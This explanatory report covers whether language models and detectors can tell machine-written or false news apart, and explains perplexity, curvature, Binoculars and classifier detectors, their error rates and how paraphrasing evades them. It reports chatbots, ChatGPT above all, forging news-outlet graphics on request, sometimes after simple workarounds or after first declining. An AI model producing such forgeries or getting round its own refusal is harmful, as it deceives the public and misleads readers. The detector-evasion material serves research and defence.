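# Can language models reliably flag fake content that the same model families generate?

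## Who wrote it and whether it is true are different questions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. LLMs power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People use these chatbots to write news stories, some of them invented, and to check whether stories are genuine. Because a few companies supply most of the popular chatbots, the model that wrote a fake and the model that checks it can easily belong to the same family, meaning that they come from one developer and share a design, training data or lineage.

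"Is this fake?" can mean "Did a machine write this?" or "Are its claims false?" Authorship detection addresses only the first question, and a truthfulness check addresses only the second. A tool can be excellent at one task and nearly useless for the other.

### From a one-line request to a news story

Suppose someone asks a model for a news report on the German chancellor's resignation. The model generates text one small piece at a time, usually a word or part of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next and adds one of the likelier ones to the text. Because the model has learned from many news reports, the likely continuation has the shape of a news report, with a place and date, a lead sentence, a quotation from a spokesperson and some background. The model includes the quotation because reports of resignations usually contain one, even if nobody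 ever said it.

XplaiNLP's *Interview with BR* summarises the view of Vera Schmitt of TU Berlin that chatbots are fundamentally unreliable for fact-checking because developers design them to generate statistically probable text, not to verify it. This design explains why a false report comes out as fluently as a true one, but it doesn't settle whether a model can recognise a falsehood. Predicting news text well takes a good deal of factual information, and developers then train models to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer.

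A forger can also start from an existing article. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) describes research that sorts AI-generated fake news by the type of prompt used, such as asking for a story on a topic or asking for an existing article to be rewritten in another style. A rewritten article can contain one false claim among genuine names, places and dates.

In August 2026, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV published a test of how easily chatbots can be used to forge news content. Schäfer writes in *Fake News* that the testers asked four chatbots widely used in Germany (ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI) to produce social media graphics and posts that looked like the work of real news outlets. They used eight false claims, among them the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Russian declaration of war, election fraud, and falsehoods about vaccines and climate change.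 Most of the fakes imitated Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme. The testers also tried a sample of other outlets, including Bild, Der Spiegel, the BBC and the New York Times.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT produced most of the fakes immediately and the rest after simple workarounds, and that its results were the most convincing. In one run it made a screenshot of an invented Tagesschau article, including the desktop and browser window, and wrote that this made the picture look more realistic. It would not imitate the BBC or the New York Times. Gemini imitated both, but its images were visibly worse. Copilot complied but always added a small label marking the image as AI-generated. Meta AI produced something only once, and left out the false claim.

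CORRECTIV cautions that other prompts or outlets could give other results, so the ranking of the four products deserves little weight. The fakes were also images of posts and screenshots, with a few lines of text in a broadcaster's design. They show how readily a chatbot will make a false claim look like a broadcaster's news, but not how a careful reader would judge a full-length invented article. It is harder to dispute that such fakes are easy to make. Sommerhalder (2026) reports in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* that chatbots, ChatGPT above all, would also fake posts by Swiss media. And days before CORRECTIV published, an invented Tagesschau report linking Russia to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade, apparently made with ChatGPT, had spread on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook.

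### Why people put the question to a chatbot

People ask chatbots to check facts partly because it is convenient. On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

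The habit is smaller but growing outside X. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) discusses a survey in which 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up three percentage points from a year before. Around a third reported using one to evaluate news sources, for instance by asking how reliable a source was. This use ranked somewhat higher in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom or trust in the news tends to be low. Most people said they had little trust in news from chatbots, but those who used chatbots for news trusted it a good deal more.

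Tests of how well chatbots judge whether claims are true have had mixed results. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting neutrally worded questions to Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims its reporters were checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. It gave no total for the questions asked, so the count is not an error rate, and Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers. NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots for false claims, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and they repeated the falsehood more than 28% of the time. Chatbots did better in a test NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots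 mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not passing them on uncritically. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on which claims are tested.

### Four kinds of article

An article can be written by a person or a machine, and it can be true or false, which gives four kinds of article. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) studied all four in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* because most earlier work had covered only some of them. Some researchers had assumed that people wrote all news, and others had counted every machine-written article as fake.

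| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | A reporter's accurate account of a council meeting | A hoax that a person made up |
| **Machine-written** | An LLM's faithful paraphrase of that account | An LLM's report of a resignation that never happened |

People forget that machine-written text can be true. Su and colleagues point out that reputable news agencies use AI to draft or improve their articles. A check that treats machine authorship as a sign of falsehood will flag those articles and miss hoaxes written by people.

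Software very easily learns to detect who wrote a text instead of whether it is true if the two are linked in its training examples. In one experiment, Su and colleagues trained a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate real news from fake. All the real articles in its training set were machine paraphrases, and all the fake ones were human-written. The classifier then recognised only 4.41% of machine-written fakes as fake. Apparently it had learned who wrote the articles, because that pattern was easier to find and gave the right answers in training. When the researchers made a third of the fake training examples machine-written, the figure rose to 98.04%.

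Human readers also answer the two questions with different accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 participants rate news fragments on two separate scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. Participants could not reliably tell machine text from human text, but about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison with human writing rests on few items. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that participants judged the truth of machine-written text more accurately than its origin. When the text was true, they judged its truth correctly 65.8% of the time and its origin 44.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. For fakes, the figures were 75.1% and 58.6%.

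The confusion also appears in chatbots' answers. In one error listed by Full Fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The footage was real but was circulating with a false caption, so even a correct answer about its origin would not have told the reader that the caption was false.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that someone has set. The detection rate is the share of the texts it is meant to catch that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. For example, a detector that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

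A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate, and the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random target item above a random non-target one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a newsroom can't tell from it how many honest articles a detector will flag at the threshold in use.

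All three measures depend on what counts as a target. In an invented example, machines wrote 1,000 of 10,000 articles and people wrote the other 9,000. The false articles are 200 of the machine-written ones and 300 of the human-written ones. An authorship detector catches 90% of the machine-written articles with a false positive rate of 1%, and both rates are the same for true and false articles. Real detectors' error rates vary widely, but these would be good ones.

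| Kind of article (invented figures) | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, false | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Machine-written, true | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Human-written, false | 300 | 3 | 297 |
| Human-written, true | 8,700 | 87 | 8,613 |
| All | 10,000 | 990 | 9,010 |

The detector flags 990 articles, of which 900 are machine-written, a good result for authorship detection. But only 183 of the 990 are false, so an editor who deleted everything flagged would delete 807 true articles and miss 317 of the 500 false ones. As a check for truthfulness, the detector has a detection rate of 36.6% and a false positive rate of about 8.5%. If its output is only "flag" or "pass", and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.945 for authorship and about 0.64 for truth.

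Even a detector that always identified authorship correctly would flag all 1,000 machine-written articles, 800 of which are true, and pass all 300 false articles written by people. The editor would still have a problem if machines had written all 500 false articles. The original detector would then catch 450 of them, but 540 of its 990 flags would be on true articles.

False positives matter just as much when the check is about truth. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) distinguish two errors, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. They examined posts on X from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If that share is roughly right, a checker that always answered "false" would catch every falsehood but still give users the wrong answer about half the time.

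The "if" is needed because Grok's own verdicts are the standard here. Wack and Warren also put a sample of 600 queries to Perplexity. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" answers and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but two chatbots can also agree because both have made the same mistake.

### Falsehoods on request and falsehoods by mistake

An instructed falsehood is a false statement that a language model writes because a user asked for it or supplied it. When a model writes a false statement as though it were true and nobody asked for a falsehood, the statement is an unintended error.

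The fakes in the CORRECTIV test were made on request. In one run, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help make a graphic that looked like a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact, then generated it anyway. It had therefore identified the problem before it made the graphic. Likewise, a model asked for an article on a long-debunked vaccine myth may have the information that refutes what it writes. That information is in principle still available if someone asks the same model in a new conversation whether the article is true.

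In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini were all still naming Pope Francis as head of the Catholic Church, although he had died in April. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* lists this as a recurring error in answers about the news. Nobody had asked the models for false information, and they most likely made the error because they had learned from text written before his death. Copilot relied largely on OpenAI's models at the time, so it would be expected to share ChatGPT's error, but Gemini comes from a different company. If any of the three had checked an article that called Francis the reigning pope, the same gap in its knowledge could have caused it to miss the error.

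Web search can fill such gaps, but it can also create new ones. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they had adopted live web search. Over the same year, the rate at which they repeated false claims almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots treating unreliable websites as credible, including sites that propagandists had set up for the purpose. If a chatbot writes a false story based on such a site, a second chatbot that searches the web may well find the same site and treat it as confirmation.

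A single article can contain both falsehoods the user asked for and errors the model introduced. For example, a user may tell the model to write that a chancellor resigned in August, when he didn't, and the model may add a wrong date for the last election without being asked. The model may also lack the information to recognize a requested claim as false. If its training ended in the spring, it has no stored information about whether the chancellor resigned in August. The finished text doesn't show which false statements came from the user and which came from the model.

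The question of inherited blind spots differs for instructed falsehoods and unintended errors. For instructed falsehoods, the question is whether a model that wrote a false story on request will apply its knowledge when prompted to check that story. For unintended errors, it is whether the gap in knowledge that caused the error also causes the checker to miss it, and how widely other models, from the same family or other companies, share such gaps. In both cases, a single missed falsehood is weak evidence of a blind spot, because checkers miss falsehoods from every source. A blind spot for the family's own output would mean that a model misses falsehoods from itself or related models more often than equally difficult falsehoods from elsewhere.

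## How authorship detectors work and how often they err

Most authorship detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or apply a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Neither method checks whether the claims in the text are true.

### Perplexity

To measure predictability, a detector needs a scoring model, which is an ordinary language model that computes the same kind of next-word probabilities as when it writes, but for existing text. For each token (a word or part of one), the detector keeps only the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a text begins with "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If the next word in the text is "Biden", the detector records 0.24.

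Multiplying hundreds of these probabilities would give a vanishingly small number, so detectors average their logarithms instead. With the sign reversed, the average is the text's log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/L) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(L)]

Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p(i) over a text's L tokens, where p(i) is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i. A text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a log-perplexity of 1.04. Its perplexity is e to that power, or about 2.8, which is equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the log-perplexity to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.3.

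Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because models tend to generate likely tokens, while people choose words to express what they mean. The simplest detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

Detecting machine text by its low perplexity fails when the topic is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The scoring model gave the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" would have been easy to predict from the request, but a detector receives only the answer.

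### Probability curvature

One way round this is to compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself, which share its topic. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed a detector that does so in three steps:

1. A second, smaller model makes about 100 altered copies of the text. For each copy, it blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with plausible words.
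2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's value and divides by the spread of the copies' values. It flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

The idea is that a model's own text lies near a local peak in the probabilities the model assigns, so almost any change makes the text less likely. "Curvature" refers to the shape of that peak. Changes to human text can make it more or less likely.

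DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. Mitchell and colleagues made these "fake news articles", as they call them, by having the model continue the first 30 tokens of real articles. The test therefore measured how well DetectGPT identifies machine-written text, regardless of whether the text is true.

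DetectGPT has to score about a hundred copies of every text. It also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, which is impossible if the developer doesn't release the probabilities. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of the cost by leaving the text as it is. At each position, their method draws alternative tokens from the probabilities that the model has already computed there, and asks how the actual token compares with them:

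curvature = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the expected log-probability of the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation. For example, if a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, μ is −1.03. The most likely token has a log-probability of −0.69, above μ, and the least likely has one of −1.61, below it. Consistently choosing more likely words over a few hundred tokens produces a high score. Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0.

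Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes to finish a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. Using substitute models to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, it reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

### Binoculars

Hans and colleagues' own detector, Binoculars, corrects for odd topics by using two closely related scoring models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, averaged over every position in the text:

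B = log PPL / log X-PPL

A strange topic makes the next word harder for any model to predict, so it raises both numbers but changes their ratio much less. Binoculars labels a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, while human texts average around 1.

In tests by Hans and colleagues on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It missed much of the machine text in languages that its scoring models handle poorly. It can also mistake a text that models have memorised for one that a model wrote. The US Constitution scored 0.76, which counts as machine-written, and Binoculars misclassified three of the 11 famous texts that they tried.

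### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples of human and machine text, adjusting its parameters until its output separates the two. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts, on 3,164 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT and a machine rewrite of each one.

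Commercial detectors work on the same principle with far more data. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero uses a neural network trained on human text and the output of several LLMs, and labels a text "human", "mixed" or "AI". Pangram, a rival product, trains on human text and machine text generated to closely match it, so that the detector can't rely on topic or format to tell them apart.

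This approach is weaker on new models because they write differently from the models in the training examples. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same abstracts, and set every classifier to flag 1% of the human-written abstracts. A classifier trained on a version's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. When they trained a classifier only on rewrites by the same developer's earlier versions, it caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way. It caught only 26.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

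Whether two models belonged to the same family did not reliably predict whether a detector trained on one would work on the other. A classifier trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the human abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4, while one trained on a late version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of those rewritten by Meta's Llama 3.3. Vocabulary was a better predictor. The more two versions differed in the words they used, the less well detection transferred between them. Because all the machine texts were rewrites, the percentages don't apply to articles that a model writes from scratch. The comparison between versions is still fair, because every version received the same abstracts and instructions.

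### Where to put the threshold

Testers usually set the threshold using texts they know people wrote. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set it at the score that only 1% of a set of human documents exceeded, then measured errors on other documents. The false positive rate on the new human documents was about 1%, as intended.

Loosening a detector's threshold makes it flag more essays, including more that were written without AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from applicants to an American master's programme before and after ChatGPT's release. When they counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence, it flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of applicants in 2025, and wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants in the three years before ChatGPT was in use.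 When they also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence labels, the share for 2025 rose to 75.6%, and the share of earlier applicants wrongly flagged rose to between 4.7% and 6.8%.

The strict rule wrongly flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of individual essays. The rate per applicant was higher because each applicant submitted at least five essays, and one false alarm was enough to flag the applicant. A newspaper that screens every article would face the same problem, since a low error rate per article can still lead to false accusations against many reporters over a year.

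Running several detectors also multiplies false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. Together they flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of them but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Published methods on unmodified text

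Two studies from 2026 measured how much unmodified machine text published methods catch at a false positive rate of 1%. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used news, stories and web text from four fairly small models whose parameters are public. Shill and Nandi used a sample from RAID, a large public collection for testing detectors, that covered eight types of text by 11 models.

| Detector | Detection rate in Perrone and Romano | Detection rate in Shill and Nandi |
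|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 74% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 38% to 69%, depending on the scoring model |
| RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing | 66.8% | 24% |
| Classifiers built on RoBERTa (a different one in each study) | under 3% | 23% |
| Average log-probability alone | not tested | 21% |

Results differ as much between the columns as between many of the detectors. Shill and Nandi found that, for eight of their nine detectors, which model wrote the text affected the results more than any deliberate alteration did. A detection rate therefore depends on the collection of texts as well as the detector. Both tests are recent, but their machine text comes from small or older models, so they are weak evidence of how Binoculars would do on the newest chatbots.

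Ranking the detectors by AUROC would have been misleading in Shill and Nandi's test. RADAR had the highest AUROC of all nine, 0.874 against 0.854 for Binoculars, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 24% of machine texts while Binoculars caught 74%. RADAR's higher AUROC came from thresholds that would wrongly flag too many human-written texts to be useful.

### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors advertise very high accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects several of these claims. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text with almost no false positives, and GPTZero advertises an average accuracy of 99.76% with a false positive rate of 0.08%. These figures come from the companies' own tests.

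Independent researchers have largely confirmed that the leading products rarely flag human writing:

| Test | Human texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT | Pangram flagged 1 (0.02%) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) | 20,100 web pages from a control period | Pangram flagged 2 (0.01%) |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays from before ChatGPT was in use | Pangram flagged at most 0.1% as "AI" in any year, GPTZero at most 0.3% |
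| *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) | 200 texts of various types | Neither product flagged any |

The last result doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would still make no errors on 200 texts about one time in eight. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, though Pangram's results in the same study were at least as good. Both products did worse when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, with Pangram flagging between 6.3% and 11.9% of the earlier applicants. Anyone who treats "mixed" as proof of AI use will falsely accuse many more people than the headline figures suggest.

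In the invented example of 9,000 human-written articles, a false positive rate of 1% produced 90 false accusations. A rate of 0.02% would produce about two. The difference matters because organisations now act on these results. Nakajima and Mizuno recount that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4% of the track, without review.

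Evidence on how much machine text the products miss is thinner and less consistent. *Synthetic Sources?* reports that both Pangram and GPTZero caught every text in a sample from recent leading models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second. A third product, Originality.ai, caught a good deal of machine text but also flagged more human text. In the study of web pages, Pangram caught only 70.8% of machine texts in languages other than English. The rewritten abstracts were much harder to detect, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of them, depending on the model.

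The two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, disagree about some news articles. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote these articles. Pangram seldom flags human text in other tests, so GPTZero probably missed AI writing in most of the 108 cases, but an editor couldn't be sure about any one disputed article.

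### Non-native writers and the detectors of 2023

Much of the distrust of detectors dates to 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its public classifier because of low accuracy. OpenAI had trained it on text from 34 language models, according to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023).

Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues tested commercial detectors on essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. Hans and colleagues report that the detectors wrongly marked between 48% and 76% of the essays as machine-written. A likely reason is that the essays had low perplexity. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and familiar constructions, which a scoring model can easily predict.

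Later tests have not found the same bias in the detectors and writers they covered. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners, and it correctly classified 99.67% of them as human. The result was the same after the essays' grammar was corrected. Isley and colleagues compared false positive rates among the applicants who applied before ChatGPT and found no difference for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

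These results are good evidence that a detector can avoid penalising non-native writers, but they don't show that every product on the market does. Applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than many people who take the TOEFL. None of the later studies repeated the 2023 test with the same essays.

### A limit on every possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well any detector could possibly do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any collection of texts, a random human text has some chance of belonging to it, and so does a random machine text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest gap between these two chances across all possible collections. TV is 0 if people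 and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are themselves one such collection. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Applying this limit at every false positive rate and computing the area under the resulting curve gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of machine texts. A detector could catch 90% at that rate only if TV were at least 0.89.

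The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence for this in the GPT-2 family, where larger models came closer to human text on a simplified measure that sorted all tokens into five groups. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that this trend would continue, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models of the time and developers now train chatbots for goals other than imitating human text.

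The 2026 results support the doubters for ordinary, unmodified output. In Perrone and Romano's test, Binoculars caught 93.5% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between those texts and human writing was about 0.92 or more. Someone could still reduce that distance by training a model to imitate human writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the bound concerns a judgement about one sample, and that more text makes the task easier. Suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. After a single toss, the best guess about which coin it was is right 55% of the time. After 400 tosses, a guess based on the majority is right about 98% of the time. Similarly, if human and machine text differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially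 fast as n grows. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two independent texts from the same source instead of one. Longer texts also helped, but each sentence in an article adds less information than an independent sample would, because the sentences share a topic and depend on each other.

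Shill and Nandi tested detectors on documents cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while Binoculars' held steady. RADAR seemed to improve, but at the same threshold it wrongly flagged 61% of the 50-word texts written by humans.

The reply of Chakraborty and colleagues applies well to an investigator who suspects that a social media account is automated, because the investigator can collect hundreds of its posts. A reader with one short news post doesn't have that much text to test, and collecting more posts helps only if they all come from the same kind of author.

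## What paraphrasing does to detection and to the facts

A false news report might include the sentence "The chancellor resigned on Monday after losing his party's support." A paraphrase might read, "Deserted by his own party, Germany's head of government stepped down at the start of the week." Almost every word is different, so a scoring model computes different probabilities and a trained classifier receives different words as input. But both sentences make the same claim, so if the chancellor did not resign, both are false.

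Shill and Nandi tested detectors on documents in which software had replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms. At a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human documents, Binoculars caught 30% of the altered machine texts, down from 74% before the change. Machine text tends to use likely words, and a synonym is usually less likely, so the swap moved Binoculars' scores for machine text towards the human range more than twice as far as it moved its scores for human text. The two trained classifiers, which respond more to style than to word probabilities, lost only six to eight percentage points, but they had caught less than a quarter of the machine texts to begin with.

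The effect of a full paraphrase is harder to predict because the model that rewrites the text also chooses the new words, and it may well choose likely ones.

### The 2023 results and the retrieval defence

Much of the belief that paraphrasing defeats detectors goes back to *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), in which Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to rewrite whole paragraphs. They trained it on novels with more than one English translation, because two translations of a passage express the same meaning in different words. They ran DIPPER once on texts from several language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strongest rewriting reduced DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2 XL from 70.3% to 4.6%. On text from GPT-3.5, the rate for OpenAI's classifier fell from 30% to 15.6%. According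 to an automatic measure of meaning, between 88% and 99% of the paraphrases were closer to their originals than a typical human paraphrase is.

Even without paraphrasing, no detector in the test caught more than 30% of GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia articles at that false positive rate. The study is good evidence about the detectors of 2023, but later ones may behave differently.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses stored outputs instead of word statistics. The company that runs a model stores everything the model generates. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches the store for a close match in content and flags the text if it finds one. With 15 million stored outputs, this method found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection modelled on books and 80.4% in one modelled on Wikipedia, again at a false positive rate of 1%. It needed about 50 tokens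 of text to work well, and with 20 it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases.

Only the model's owner can run such a service, and it recognises only that owner's output. It can't cover models that people download and run themselves, and its answers could reveal something about other users' private conversations. Repeated paraphrasing also weakens it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* describes a later experiment in which five rounds cut the method's accuracy by 75%, although the texts may have lost their original meaning by then.

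### Rewritten human text and rewritten machine text

Forgers and honest reporters can both start from something a person wrote. ARB, a benchmark Perrone and Romano published in July 2026, separates paraphrases of human text from paraphrases of machine text. For each of 1,800 human texts, each of the four small models tested produced three versions: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own new text. All the versions go back to the same human text, and every comparison uses the same human originals, so differences in topic can't explain the results.

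| Version of the text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text on the topic | 93.5% | 91.2% | 66.8% |
| Model's own text, rewritten by the same model | 83.0% | 78.3% | 64.6% |
| Human text, rewritten by a model | 15.1% | 30.8% | 12.2% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the two best detectors flagged 78% to 83% of paraphrased machine text, but only 15% to 31% of human text that an LLM had rewritten.

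ARB can't separate the effect of who first wrote a text from the effect of heavier rewriting, because the models changed the human texts more. On a scale where 0 means no change, the edit distance was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for the models' own. Perrone and Romano also didn't test what happens when one model rewrites another's text. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) found a similar asymmetry with 11 detectors, which coped with repeatedly paraphrased machine text but failed on paraphrased human text.

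Commercial products are more sensitive to this kind of rewriting. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–2015. Whether these flags are correct depends on whether an institution allows AI editing.

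### Paraphrasing both sides

Most tests of paraphrasing alter the machine text and compare it with untouched human writing. Shill and Nandi's October 2026 study included DIPPER paraphrases of both kinds of text. In the usual comparison, paraphrasing seemed to help detection. AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, and for Binoculars it went from 0.854 to 0.935. But at a false positive rate of 1%, all nine caught fewer machine texts than before, and Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Both results can occur because paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike. Fewer of them overlapped with ordinary human scores, which raises AUROC, but fewer were extreme enough to pass a strict threshold.

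Paraphrasing also made human writing look more machine-like. Thresholds that had flagged 1% of human documents flagged up to 20% of the paraphrased ones, depending on the detector. When Shill and Nandi compared paraphrased machine text with paraphrased human text, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.81, lower than without paraphrasing.

Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human documents, close to the 15.1% in ARB, but the two studies score these flags differently. Shill and Nandi count them as false accusations against human authors, while Perrone and Romano count them as correct detections of an LLM's involvement.

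Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing every text before scoring it weakened Fast-DetectGPT. A checker might try this if a paraphraser leaves its own traces, since a forger can't control the paraphraser's output. On 100 human and 100 machine documents, with five paraphrases of each, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The average gap between machine and human scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, because the paraphraser had overwritten much of the original wording that distinguished the two kinds of text.

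In this last test, scores fell for both groups, so the paraphrases looked less machine-like than the originals. In the larger experiment, by contrast, DIPPER made human text look more machine-like. Whether paraphrasing has that effect therefore depends on the combination of paraphraser and detector.

### Why plain and guided rewriting differ

A model told only to reword a text will write in its usual style, which may be as easy to detect as that of the model that wrote the original. Perrone and Romano cite tests from *Detecting the Machine* (2026) in which every detector's AUROC stayed the same or rose after a second model lightly rewrote machine text. Even after the heaviest rewriting, every detector's AUROC was above 0.857.

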